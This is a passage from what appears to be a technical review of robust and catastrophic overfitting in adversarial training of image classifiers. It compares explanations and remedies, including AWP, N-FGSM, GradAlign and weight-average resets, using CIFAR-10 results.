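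Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, also found that flatness decreases during robust overfitting. Rescaling the weights can make a network look flatter without changing its behaviour, but it does not affect their measures. Dong and colleagues compared four measures of network complexity on models that included some trained with random labels. Flatness in weight space was a more reliable guide to the robust generalization gap than the size of the weights or the curvature of the loss around each image.

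However, flatness is more closely related to the gap between training and test robustness than to test robustness. Of the methods compared in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, early stopping gave the flattest loss surface but not the most robust model, because robust training accuracy was only about 60 percent when training stopped. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84 percent on the training images and 43 percent on the test images. Since robust test accuracy fell over those later epochs, the gap must have grown by more than the roughly 24 points gained on the training images.

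The direct test is adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which adds a second attack, this time on the weights:

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in each layer l

Here ρ is the average loss on perturbed training images, v is the change to the weights w, and γ limits the size of v relative to w. At each step, AWP moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the original weights. This produced flatter minima and almost removed the decline in test robustness. But requiring low loss at all nearby weights also makes it harder for the network to fit individual images, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of sharpness and memorization.

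### The learning rate and the strength of the attack

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) distinguish adversarial training from ordinary training by describing it as a game between an attacker that perturbs the images to raise the loss and a trainer that updates the weights to lower it. While the learning rate stays high, the two are in balance and robustness levels off. Cutting the learning rate lets the trainer fit finer detail, but the attack stays the same.

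Wang, Li and colleagues think this does harm through non-robust features, which are patterns that help identify a class but can be changed by a small perturbation. Suppose the attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a training photograph of a dog. Before the learning rate is cut, the network labels the result a cat. Afterwards, it memorizes the correct answer, so it learns to associate some cat-like patterns with dogs. An attacker can then make it mistake a new photograph of a cat for a dog by adding more of those patterns, which is easier than adding dog-like ones.

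They checked several consequences of this idea:

- They saved perturbed training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested them again from epoch 150 onwards. Without a learning-rate cut, the network classified fewer than 25 percent correctly. After a cut, it classified most of them correctly.
- If the network had often mistaken dogs for cats in training before the cut, it became more likely to mistake cats for dogs in testing afterwards. This correlation across pairs of classes grew steadily after the cut and was almost absent without one.
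- After the cut, successful attacks on test images contained fewer and fewer features of the class that the network wrongly predicted.
- Adding stronger non-robust features to the training images made the decline worse, but much less so without a cut.

The reversal between pairs of classes is especially informative because neither noisy labels nor sharp minima would predict it. It is still a correlation, and it depends on the cut.

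In experiments without a learning rate cut, test robustness did not decline by the end of training. When Wang, Li and colleagues cut the rate at different epochs, robustness declined after the cut each time, and larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, produced larger declines.

Test robustness can also fall without a cut in the learning rate, as Rice and colleagues showed in their SVHN runs. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, kept the rate at 0.01 throughout and saw the same decline on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This supports the suggestion by Rice and colleagues that a low learning rate triggers the decline, rather than the cut itself. The imbalance explanation is consistent with this, since a low rate gives the trainer its advantage from the start.

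### Bounds that grow with training time

Stability theory offers a mathematical reason why the generalization gap might grow during training. It concerns how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. If the replacement changes the expected loss on any input by at most ε, the expected generalization gap is at most ε.

If two training runs use datasets that differ in a single example, both runs train on the same example in most steps. In ordinary training with a smooth, convex loss and a small enough learning rate, these steps do not move the two networks' weights further apart. In adversarial training, the networks can receive different perturbations of the same example, up to 2ε apart, and so have different gradients even when their weights are almost identical. Each step can therefore move their weights further apart.

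For a loss that is convex in the weights, Xiao and colleagues obtain

gap ≤ 2L(L_zε + L/n) · αT

In this bound, n is the number of training examples, α is the learning rate and T is the number of steps. L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. At ε = 0, only the ordinary term in L/n remains, which is small when there are many examples. Both terms grow with T, but the adversarial term does not shrink as n increases.

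Adding the error from incomplete training gives a bound on how far the model is from the best possible one:

2L(L_zε + L/n) · αT + D²/(αT) + L²α

D is the distance from the initial weights to the best weights. The first term grows with training and the second shrinks, so the bound falls to a minimum and then rises. In an invented example with L = D = 1 and n = 50,000, the minimum is at αT ≈ 158 when there is no perturbation. If 2L_zε = 0.01, it is at αT ≈ 10, about 16 times sooner.

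This resembles the observed peak and decline, but it describes an upper limit on the error, which can rise while the true error falls. Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for certain convex losses, the adversarial part of the distance between the two sets of weights grows at least in proportion to √T. This shows that the extra drift can be real, but not that test error must rise.

A second theorem drops the assumption of a convex loss, which deep networks do not satisfy, but it requires a bounded loss and a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. Typical runs keep the rate constant for many epochs. Both theorems also assume that the ordinary loss is smooth. Networks with ReLU activations do not strictly meet this condition, though Xiao and colleagues cite results showing that very large networks nearly do. *PRBench* adapts the second theorem to classifiers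 trained with cross-entropy, under similar assumptions, and again finds a limit that grows linearly with T. After enough steps, such a limit exceeds any possible value of a bounded loss and provides no information.

*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) tests the role of smoothness by changing the training algorithm. It uses the Moreau envelope, a standard smooth approximation of a function whose slope changes abruptly. The modified algorithm removes the extra term from the bound and also reduced robust overfitting in practice, which supports the theory better than the bound alone does.

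The main weakness of these bounds is how they treat data. Their adversarial term does not depend on the number of training images, yet generated images nearly eliminated the decline in test robustness on CIFAR-10. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out the related limitation that uniform stability does not depend on the distribution of the examples.

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) extended the convex bound to training across several computers that hold separate data and exchange weights with their neighbours. ("Diffusion" refers to this exchange, not to image generation.) They tested the bound with logistic regression on ten computers, each with ten training examples. The robust generalization gap grew with both the radius and the number of steps. This confirms the predicted trends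 where the assumptions hold, but is only weak evidence about deep networks.

### Theory for wide networks and transformers

Other theorists simplify the network instead of the loss. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation, a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training, and it behaves much like a linear model. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang (2025) showed that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes such networks less robust. This result addresses the question more directly than a bound on the gap, because it concerns robustness getting worse over time.

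It is unclear how far this applies to practical networks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cites a proof that networks trained in this regime remain vulnerable to attack, which suggests the approximation may leave out whatever makes adversarial training work. Most other theoretical analyses cover linear models.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues' analysis of transformers shows that memorization need not be harmful. Their proof covers a two-layer transformer and assumes the attack always finds the worst perturbation. At moderate perturbation radii, the attention weights stay close to their nearly uniform starting values, so the transformer behaves like a linear model.

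Memorization is harmless in their artificial data, perhaps because the noise in each image is perpendicular to the patterns that identify the classes. Memorizing that noise need not distort what the network has learned about those patterns. In the explanation by Wang, Li and colleagues, the network memorizes features of one class under the label of another, which conflicts with what it has learned. If that is the important difference, the harm depends on what the network memorizes as well as how closely it fits the training images.

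### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Each of the four main explanations led to a training method that largely prevents the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18. MLCAT, from Yu and colleagues, raises the loss of images that the network already fits well. The version compared here does this by perturbing the weights. ReBAT, from Wang, Li and colleagues, combines a smaller learning-rate cut with a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to those of its averaged weights. The entries are test accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent.

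| Method | Explanation behind it | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | None | 47.5 | 42.3 |
| Temporal ensembling | Noisy labels | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| AWP | Sharp minima | 50.1 | 49.9 |
| MLCAT | Small-loss images | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| ReBAT | Attacker–trainer imbalance | 51.1 | 51.2 |

These methods all work, and each makes it harder for the network to fit its training images closely, so the success of any one is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The explanations also overlap. A network that bends its decision boundaries around individual images is likely to be sensitive to small changes in its weights, so memorization could cause sharp minima. Stability theory formalizes a similar idea as sensitivity to a single training example.

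Varying the attack strength separates the explanations better. If one-hot labels become less appropriate as the radius grows, the decline in test robustness should keep growing too. Wang, Li and colleagues increased the radius from 0 to 20/255, along with the number of PGD steps, and found that the decline was largest at around 10/255 and smaller beyond that. They argue that a very strong attack prevents the network from memorizing non-robust features. The result could also be consistent with label memorization if the network can no longer fit the hardest images at large radii. The decline may also be smaller at these radii because the model is less robust before the decline begins.

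In another experiment, they strengthened the attack only after the learning-rate cut, raising the training radius from 8/255 to as much as 16/255 while still testing at 8/255. This reduced the decline in test robustness, although the largest radius also lowered robustness overall. The result supports the idea of an imbalance and fits the view that the usual attack becomes too weak for well-fitted images. Noisy labels explain it less well, because a larger radius should make the labels noisier. The stability bound also grows with the radius, but it applies to the gap at the training radius, not at a smaller one.

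Wang, Li and colleagues also object that label memorization cannot explain why ordinary training avoids robust overfitting, since ordinary networks can memorize labels too. Dong and colleagues partly answer this objection: ordinary training does not perturb images, so each one-hot label still describes the image it was made for.

The removal experiment by Yu and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the imbalance explanation. That explanation attributes the false associations to the network later memorizing perturbed images that it misclassified before the learning-rate cut. These images have a large loss, so removing them should have reduced the decline, unless the remaining images were enough to create the same associations. Repeating the removal and measuring the correlation between class pairs would test whether they were.

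## Runs that show both failures, and theories that join them

Researchers usually study catastrophic overfitting in one-step training and robust overfitting in multi-step training, but each also occurs in the other kind. Several groups have therefore looked for a common cause. A shared explanation would have to account for why PGD defeats a catastrophically overfitted model on its training images, while a robustly overfitted model resists PGD on its training images better than it did before overfitting.

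### Robust overfitting in one-step training

When Rice and colleagues shortened the FGSM step from 10/255 to 7/255, training no longer collapsed, but robust test error still rose late in the run. Their one-step training under an ℓ2 limit showed the same pattern. The table compares these runs with PGD training on CIFAR-10, with test errors in percent.

| Limit on the attack | Training attack | Robust, best | Robust, final | Increase |
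|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | FGSM, step of 7/255 | 53.7 | 59.8 | 6.1 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | One step | 29.2 | 31.6 | 2.4 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 | PGD-10 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |

Under the ℓ2 limit, one-step and ten-step training gave nearly the same errors and nearly the same increase in robust error. Clean test error fell slightly in all four runs. Robust error here is measured with PGD, so a slowly widening attack gap could account for part of the increase in the FGSM runs. Measuring PGD error on the training images would show how much of the increase the gap explains.

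A second one-step method, GAT, gives a similar result. It adds a term to the attack's loss to find a better direction for its single step. In *Subspace Adversarial Training*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained models with GAT and several other methods for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and measured their robust accuracy against 50-step PGD. GAT did not collapse, but its robust accuracy fell from 50.0 percent at its best to 41.4 percent at the end. PGD-10 training fell from 50.8 to 42.5 percent on the same schedule.

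Training length helps explain why the first FGSM experiments did not show this decline. When Rice and colleagues ran FGSM for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose to 0.2 and then fell to zero, the final robust error was 53.2 percent, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. Training for too many epochs caused overfitting, though the model also underperformed with too few.

### Collapse in multi-step training

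A second attack step is often enough to prevent collapse at the usual radius of 8/255. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, compared FGSM with PGD-2, PGD-4 and PGD-8 at this radius. PGD-2 used steps of 4/255, and the longer attacks used steps of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training collapsed at epoch 19, while none of the PGD runs did. On CIFAR-100, FGSM training also collapsed and the PGD runs did not.

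Training with two-step PGD (PGD-2) does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion list PGD-2 among the methods that can suffer it, and Golgooni and colleagues found that PGD-2 sometimes gave poor robust accuracy at 16/255. Both groups prevented the problem with the remedies they had designed for FGSM. Golgooni and colleagues' remedy, which ignores small gradient entries, reached about 28 percent robust accuracy with PGD-2. Because these remedies work in both settings, collapse may have a similar mechanism in one-step and two-step training.

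In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) give the clearest evidence that more PGD steps may not help. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 16/255, varying the number of steps and the step size. Training collapsed at step sizes of 12/255 or more, regardless of the number of steps. For a fixed number of steps, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the step size increased. They describe the fall as robust overfitting at first and catastrophic overfitting at the largest step sizes.

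Two features of the experiment make collapse easier to find. He, Li and colleagues turned off weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, because this made collapse more reproducible in their FGSM runs. They also scored each run by its lowest PGD-10 accuracy in the second half of training, so even a temporary collapse counts as a failure.

The one-input loss from the discussion of local linearity suggests why extra PGD steps can be useless. That loss peaks at δ = 4 within a range from 0 to 8. With a step size of 6, three quarters of the range, PGD moves from 0 to 6, where the slope is negative, so the next step returns it to 0. It keeps alternating between these two points and never reaches the peak, which it would reach with a step size of 2.

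He, Li and colleagues also ran seven PGD steps to choose a starting point before taking the usual single step. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, training still collapsed into catastrophic overfitting even with eight gradient steps in total, although it sometimes recovered for a while. Catastrophic overfitting depends on the radius and the step size as well as the number of steps.

### An attack that becomes too weak

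In *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) attribute both failures to a weak training attack, a problem they call perturbation underfitting. A weight update can lower the training loss by making the network more robust or by making the attack less effective. Ordinary adversarial training does not strengthen the attack when it becomes less effective.

They measured this weakness as a difference in loss:

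strength gap = L(x + δ_strong) − L(x + δ_train)

The strength gap is the attack gap expressed as loss instead of error. In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.4 percent at epoch 20 to zero at epoch 21, and the strength gap jumped at the same epoch. In their multi-step run, which used PGD-10, accuracy fell from 47.4 percent at epoch 30 to 31.7 percent at epoch 200, and the gap between PGD-5 and PGD-20 grew throughout.

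They then modified FGSM so that the attack could strengthen during training. The modified version stores a starting perturbation for each image and adjusts both it and the step size to raise the loss. This largely prevented the collapse and the growth of the strength gap. However, a nonzero starting point can delay collapse by itself, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a stronger attack.

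Their full method, APART, also perturbs the inputs to the network's internal blocks. After 30 epochs it had 49.3 percent accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.4 percent for PGD-10 training, and it took 29 seconds per epoch instead of 133. It also largely avoided the later decline. Without the internal perturbations, accuracy was 46.4 percent, so most of the benefit came from them rather than from a stronger attack on the image.

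The account fits catastrophic overfitting, whose definition includes a weak attack, but it is much less convincing for robust overfitting. If PGD-10 had become too weak to find harmful perturbations, a stronger attack should find them on the training images. Rice and colleagues report that robust overfitting cannot be detected on those images. The growing gap in loss between PGD-5 and PGD-20 is not conclusive evidence for the account, because such a gap can grow without many additional errors.

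Li, Liu and colleagues also argue that underfitting is the better description because PGD-10 training loses less robustness than FGSM training. But they are comparing a collapse under FGSM with a gradual decline under PGD-10. When one-step training avoids collapse, as in the ℓ2 runs and in GAT, its later decline is about as large as that of PGD-10, so stronger attacks do not consistently reduce robust overfitting.

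A different kind of weak attack could still contribute to robust overfitting. An attack may find the worst perturbation within the radius, yet the loss may stay small because the network already fits the image well. Yu and colleagues explain the harm from small-loss images this way. On this view, PGD-20 would do no better than PGD-10 on the training set, and only a larger radius would make the attack stronger. In one-step collapse, the attack fails to find perturbations that do exist, so "weak" refers to two separate problems.

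### Perturbations that the network can read

Li, Liu and colleagues concluded that FGSM perturbations turn into random noise during a collapse. They tested the perturbations on a separate network trained with PGD-10, where they did no more harm than noise. He, Li and colleagues tested the perturbations on the collapsed network itself and found that the perturbations still carried information.

Their test gives each image a random label and computes the FGSM perturbation for that label. If the perturbation did not affect the network's prediction, the prediction would match the random label about 10 percent of the time. An effective attack would lower that rate. After a collapse at 16/255, the match rate exceeded 90 percent. At 8/255, it reached about 40 percent.

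The network thus learns to recognize the label that the attack used, which He, Li and colleagues call self-fitting. This supports the backdoor explanation of collapse. It also fits the earlier result, since a signal that one network has learned to detect can act like noise on another.

They traced much of the effect to a single channel in the first layer of a network trained at 8/255. Of the layer's 64 channels, this one varied the most across FGSM-perturbed images. Removing it lowered FGSM accuracy from 99.3 to 13.0 percent but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. PGD accuracy stayed near zero, so the rest of the network was not robust either. When training continued without the channel, PGD robustness soon returned, and the next collapse came later.

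Self-fitting is a specific explanation of how a weak attack can keep the training loss low. He, Li and colleagues expect it in multi-step training too, but their evidence there is the drop in PGD accuracy rather than the random-label test. Running that test on a robustly overfitted model would show whether its perturbations also reveal their labels.

### Sudden confidence in training images

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that the share of training images with a very small loss rises suddenly when either failure begins. They call this over-memorization and also report it in ordinary training, where the share rose by 20 percentage points after the first cut in the learning rate.

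In ordinary training, the network hardly forgot the images that became easy only after the cut when Lin and colleagues stopped training on them. The average loss on those images rose by only about 0.01. Removing just these images lowered the final test error from 4.84 to 4.42 percent. Removing the images that had been easy before the cut instead raised it to 5.57 percent.

During adversarial training, the network also became more confident on the clean versions of the images, although it trained only on perturbed ones. About 90 percent of the images in the lowest tenth by clean loss were also in the lowest tenth by loss under attack. Lin and colleagues therefore used clean loss to decide which images to treat.

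Their remedy, Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM), starts partway through training and applies to images whose clean loss is below a threshold. One version leaves these images out of the weight update. The other applies standard augmentation, such as RandAugment, to them and repeats it up to a set number of times if the loss stays below the threshold. The table gives final test accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over three seeds.

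| Training | Treatment | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | None | 87.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | DOM, removal | 71.7 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Random-start FGSM | RandAugment alone | 84.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | DOM, RandAugment | 84.5 | 50.1 | 42.5 |
| PGD-10 | None | 83.6 | 45.2 | 42.7 |
| PGD-10 | DOM, removal | 80.7 | 52.5 | 32.9 |
| PGD-10 | RandAugment alone | 82.4 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
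| PGD-10 | DOM, RandAugment | 83.7 | 50.4 | 46.6 |

Augmentation helped in both kinds of training, and applying it selectively worked better than applying it to every image. But one-step training on CIFAR-100 with a different augmentation method, AugMix, still collapsed, ending with no robustness.

The removal results look good only under PGD-20. After one-step training with removal, accuracy was 30 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, whereas the gap for a healthy model is typically a few points. This points to gradient masking, though Lin and colleagues suggest that removal may discard useful information. In PGD-10 training, removal also made the decline under AutoAttack worse. Accuracy fell from a best of 42.9 percent to 32.9 percent with removal, and from 48.0 to 42.7 percent without it.

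The thresholds also make it doubtful that DOM singles out memorized images. Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. For one-step training on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 2.0, or p = 13.5 percent, barely above the 10 percent from guessing. For CIFAR-100 it was 4.6, or p = 1 percent, the same as guessing. Removal therefore excludes almost every image the network has begun to learn, until the loss on that image rises back above the threshold.

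Lin and colleagues also tried a threshold that adapts to the losses in each batch, with the same setting for both kinds of training. In one-step training, removal reduced the decline in accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.2 to 1.8 points. In multi-step training, it reduced the decline only from 7.2 to 6.3 points. If sudden confidence caused both failures in the same way, removal should have affected them more similarly.

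High confidence also means different things in the two failures. In a robustly overfitted model, it reflects a close fit to perturbed training images, and PGD has trouble reducing it. In a collapsed model, the training attack has stopped working, so the images it produces are easy to classify, but PGD still defeats the network on them. Confidence would rise in both cases even if the causes were unrelated. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of the underlying mechanisms remains open.

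### Growing gradients and a restricted set of weights

Li, Wu and colleagues connect the failures through the gradient of each image's loss with respect to the network's weights. Each training step uses the average of these gradients over a batch. The average can stay small because the individual gradients are small, or because large ones point in different directions and cancel.

To tell these cases apart, they tracked the average length of the individual gradients on a fixed batch of 256 images. In a run of random-start FGSM, this average stayed almost constant until epoch 64, then rose sharply as PGD accuracy collapsed. It also rose abruptly when robust overfitting began in PGD-10 training. Li, Wu and colleagues interpret the rise as difficulty fitting the labels of individual images.

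They tried to control this growth by limiting how the weights can change. Subspace Adversarial Training works in four steps:

1. Train normally for a while, saving the weights twice per epoch, and stop before overfitting begins.
2. Find the main directions in which the saved weights differ. One-step training on CIFAR-10 used 80 directions.
3. Return the network to its initial weights.
4. Train again, but keep only the part of each weight update that lies along the chosen directions.

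The restriction kept the individual gradients small and largely prevented both failures. The entries below are robust test accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10, measured with PGD-50 for models trained with FGSM and with PGD-20 for models trained with PGD-10.

| Training | Restricted | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | No | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Random-start FGSM | Yes | 48.2 | 47.9 |
| PGD-10 | No | 51.1 | 42.9 |
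| PGD-10 | Yes | 52.8 | 52.3 |

This is better evidence for a connection than a shared curve, because one intervention works on both failures without lowering the best accuracy. The gain also held under AutoAttack, where final accuracy for PGD-10 training was 47.9 percent with the restriction and 41.1 percent without it.

The restriction allowed random-start FGSM to train at 16/255 with steps of 20/255, settings at which it would normally collapse. The final model had 51.2 percent accuracy under PGD-50 at the usual test radius of 8/255. A weak attack therefore causes a collapse only if the weights are also free to move to a region where the attack fails.

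However, the restriction excludes every direction that was unimportant early in training, so it could prevent both robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting even if they depend on different directions. A more specific test would be to block only the directions in which a one-step run collapses and check whether robust overfitting still occurs in a PGD run.

Large gradients accompany both failures, but the effect of the learning rate is a reason to doubt that they share a single mechanism. When Li, Wu and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 just before epoch 64, catastrophic overfitting came later and the gradients grew more slowly. In PGD training, however, the same tenfold cut tends to bring on robust overfitting.

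### Features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that both failures involve forgetting features that several classes share. For example, wheels, which appear on both cars and trucks, help distinguish a truck from a frog but also raise the network's score for "car". With one-hot labels, the network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels.

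The study measures this reliance with a score called class attribution similarity (CAS). For each class, it calculates how much each feature in the network's second-last layer contributes to that class's score, averaged over perturbed test images. It then compares the classes in pairs:

CAS = sum over i ≠ j of max(C[i, j], 0)

Here C[i, j] is the cosine similarity between the contributions for classes i and j. With ten classes, CAS can range from 0 to 90, and a higher value means the classes share more features. The table gives CAS, with robust test accuracy in parentheses, for PGD training on CIFAR-10 at three radii.

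| Checkpoint | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

CAS rises until the best checkpoint and falls during robust overfitting. It falls less at larger radii, where robustness also falls less. In one-step training, CAS dropped to 2.1 after a collapse.

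But CAS does not track robustness closely enough to explain it on its own. At every radius, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than the network at epoch 10 but is more robust. The low CAS after a collapse may also be a result of the failure. A collapsed network trains on nearly clean images, and the study found that training on clean images also produces a low CAS.

A simplified model shows why training might discard shared features. It has three classes, one feature for each class and one for each pair of classes. Features that are present have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier gives weight w₁ to every class's own feature and w₂ to every shared one, with a penalty λ on large weights. For a loss based on the margin between classes, the best weights work out to

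w₁ = (μ − 2ε)/λ and w₂ = (μ − σ/√π − 2ε)/λ

with zero in place of any negative value. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the weight on shared features reaches zero at a radius of about 0.36, while the other weight stays positive up to 0.5. The study also proves that raising w₂ from zero towards w₁ always makes robust classification more likely. Training can therefore discard features that would have improved robust accuracy.

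This model cannot fully represent either failure. Its scores are linear and its classes symmetric, so one FGSM step finds the worst perturbation, which rules out catastrophic overfitting. It also averages the loss over all possible examples instead of a finite training set, so dropping the shared features would lower robust accuracy on both training and test data. In robust overfitting, however, robust accuracy rises on the training data. To explain that rise, the study adds that the network memorizes its training images.

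Training with soft labels provides some further support. When the network learned from another model's predicted probabilities as well as the usual labels, CAS stayed similar from the best checkpoint to the last, and robust overfitting was milder. But soft labels also discourage memorization of individual labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to shared features alone. A direct test would suppress those features in a robust network and then run PGD on its training images. If the network stayed robust on those images and lost robustness only on new ones, the loss of shared features could explain robust overfitting but not catastrophic overfitting.

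## Remedies for each failure and how far they transfer

Catastrophic overfitting causes a large attack gap, so its remedies either keep the one-step attack effective or repair the weights after the attack has failed. Robust overfitting raises the error on new images, and its remedies stop training early, smooth the weights or supply more varied images. Most methods target only one failure, but Subspace Adversarial Training and DOM with augmentation reduced both. According to Lin and colleagues, a remedy for one failure usually has little or no effect when applied directly to the other. The few direct tests mostly support this, though early stopping is a partial exception.

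### Stronger noise

A random start raises the radius at which FGSM training collapses, and de Jorge and colleagues took the idea further with a method called N-FGSM. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe how it differs from random-start FGSM. N-FGSM draws its noise from a range twice as wide, shortens the gradient step from 1.25ε to ε, and does not clip the result back to the radius:

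η ~ Uniform([−2ε, 2ε]^d), δ = η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

N-FGSM can change a colour value by as much as 3ε during training, or 24/255 at the usual radius of 8/255. On a linear loss, its noise cancels out on average, so it raises the loss as much as plain FGSM does. Random-start FGSM raises it only 86 percent as much.

N-FGSM is much less prone to collapse than plain FGSM, even though its perturbations are longer. Their root-mean-square change per colour value is ε√(4/3 + 1), or about 1.5ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbations, but the N-FGSM result means this cannot be the whole explanation.

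The extra noise adds almost no training time, since each training step still needs two gradient computations. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM took 2 percent longer than random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 and was 4.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

N-FGSM still collapses at larger radii. De Palma and colleagues found that these collapses made its results vary widely between runs, and they note that stronger attacks require an explicit penalty on nonlinearity.

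### A penalty on changing gradients

GradAlign adds such a penalty to FGSM training. For each image, it minimizes

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is a random point within the radius, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradients at x and x + η point the same way, the bracket is zero. If the gradients are (3, −1) and (1, 3), their cosine is 0 and the bracket is 1. FGSM would then shift the second value in opposite directions at the two points, so at least one of its steps would be a poor guide to the loss at the other point.

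The penalty only encourages the linearity that FGSM relies on. Unlike the first term, it does not directly make the loss less sensitive to perturbations, because the cosine does not depend on the gradient's length.

GradAlign works at radii where a random start fails. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, which used five seeds, random-start FGSM worked up to 9/255 but had no robustness at 10/255. GradAlign was the only fast method they considered that did not collapse, and its robustness stayed close to that of PGD-10 training.

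GradAlign's drawback is that it slows training. Its penalty contains input gradients, so training must differentiate those gradients again with respect to the weights. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds on CIFAR-10, nearly three times as long as N-FGSM, and reached almost the same AutoAttack accuracy (48.0 percent). On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, it took 35,944 seconds, a quarter longer than PGD training. N-FGSM is therefore the better choice at 8/255, and GradAlign makes most sense at radii where added noise is not enough.

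### Switching to PGD after a collapse

In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) repaired the network when a collapse occurred instead of preventing every collapse. They trained with random-start FGSM and measured PGD accuracy on a held-out batch every 20 batches. If accuracy had dropped by more than ten percentage points since the last check, they trained with PGD-10 for the next 20 batches.

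A few batches of PGD training restored robustness. Just after a recovery, one network had 40.2 percent accuracy under PGD-10 and 38.7 percent under FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The similar scores suggest that the network was robust again and that PGD was not just missing adversarial examples. A network that had never been robust would need far more training, so a collapsed network must retain much of what it learned earlier.

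The repair made longer training possible. When Li, Jana and colleagues ran random-start FGSM without it, using 25 seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, every run collapsed by epoch 70. The table compares their methods on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18 against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, 30 epochs | 46.1 | 12 |
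| Random-start FGSM with PGD repair | 48.4 | 28 |
| The same, then PGD from epoch 70 | 53.1 | 41 |
| PGD-10 throughout | 51.7 | 166 |

PGD repair also worked with plain FGSM, but collapses were much more frequent. A random start is still useful because it reduces the number of repairs, each of which takes 20 batches of computationally intensive PGD training.

### Resetting the weights to their average

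Pan repairs the weights without changing the attack. Training already keeps an exponential moving average w̄ of the weights w, updated after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Weights from 2,000 batches ago still count about 37 percent as much as the newest ones. With roughly 380 batches per epoch, the average reflects about the last five epochs. If robustness disappears within 75 batches, the weights from those batches make up less than 4 percent of the average, so the averaged model usually remains robust for a while.

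At the end of each epoch, Pan's method measures PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the method copies the average into the current weights and continues training. It allows at most five resets, with at least three epochs between them.

Pan chose the threshold from earlier runs. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points. In one run, a threshold of eight points triggered a reset at the first abnormal epoch, and the model finished with 50.6 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of ten, the same run reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and finished at 7.9 percent.

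The reset adds no computation if training already measures PGD accuracy after every epoch. But Pan applies it to a one-step method that also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. That method needs three forward passes per step, so a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the best of the faster methods and about two hours for PGD.

With the reset, all four CIFAR-10 runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.5 percent under AutoAttack, whereas two of four had collapsed without it. The evidence for the reset is weaker than this comparison suggests, because only one of the four runs triggered it. The other seed that had collapsed earlier did not collapse this time, though it was never reset. As a control, Pan reset the rescued run at a fixed epoch, regardless of the accuracy measurements, and it still reached 50.0 percent. This is evidence that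 the reset itself rescued the run, but it comes from a single seed.

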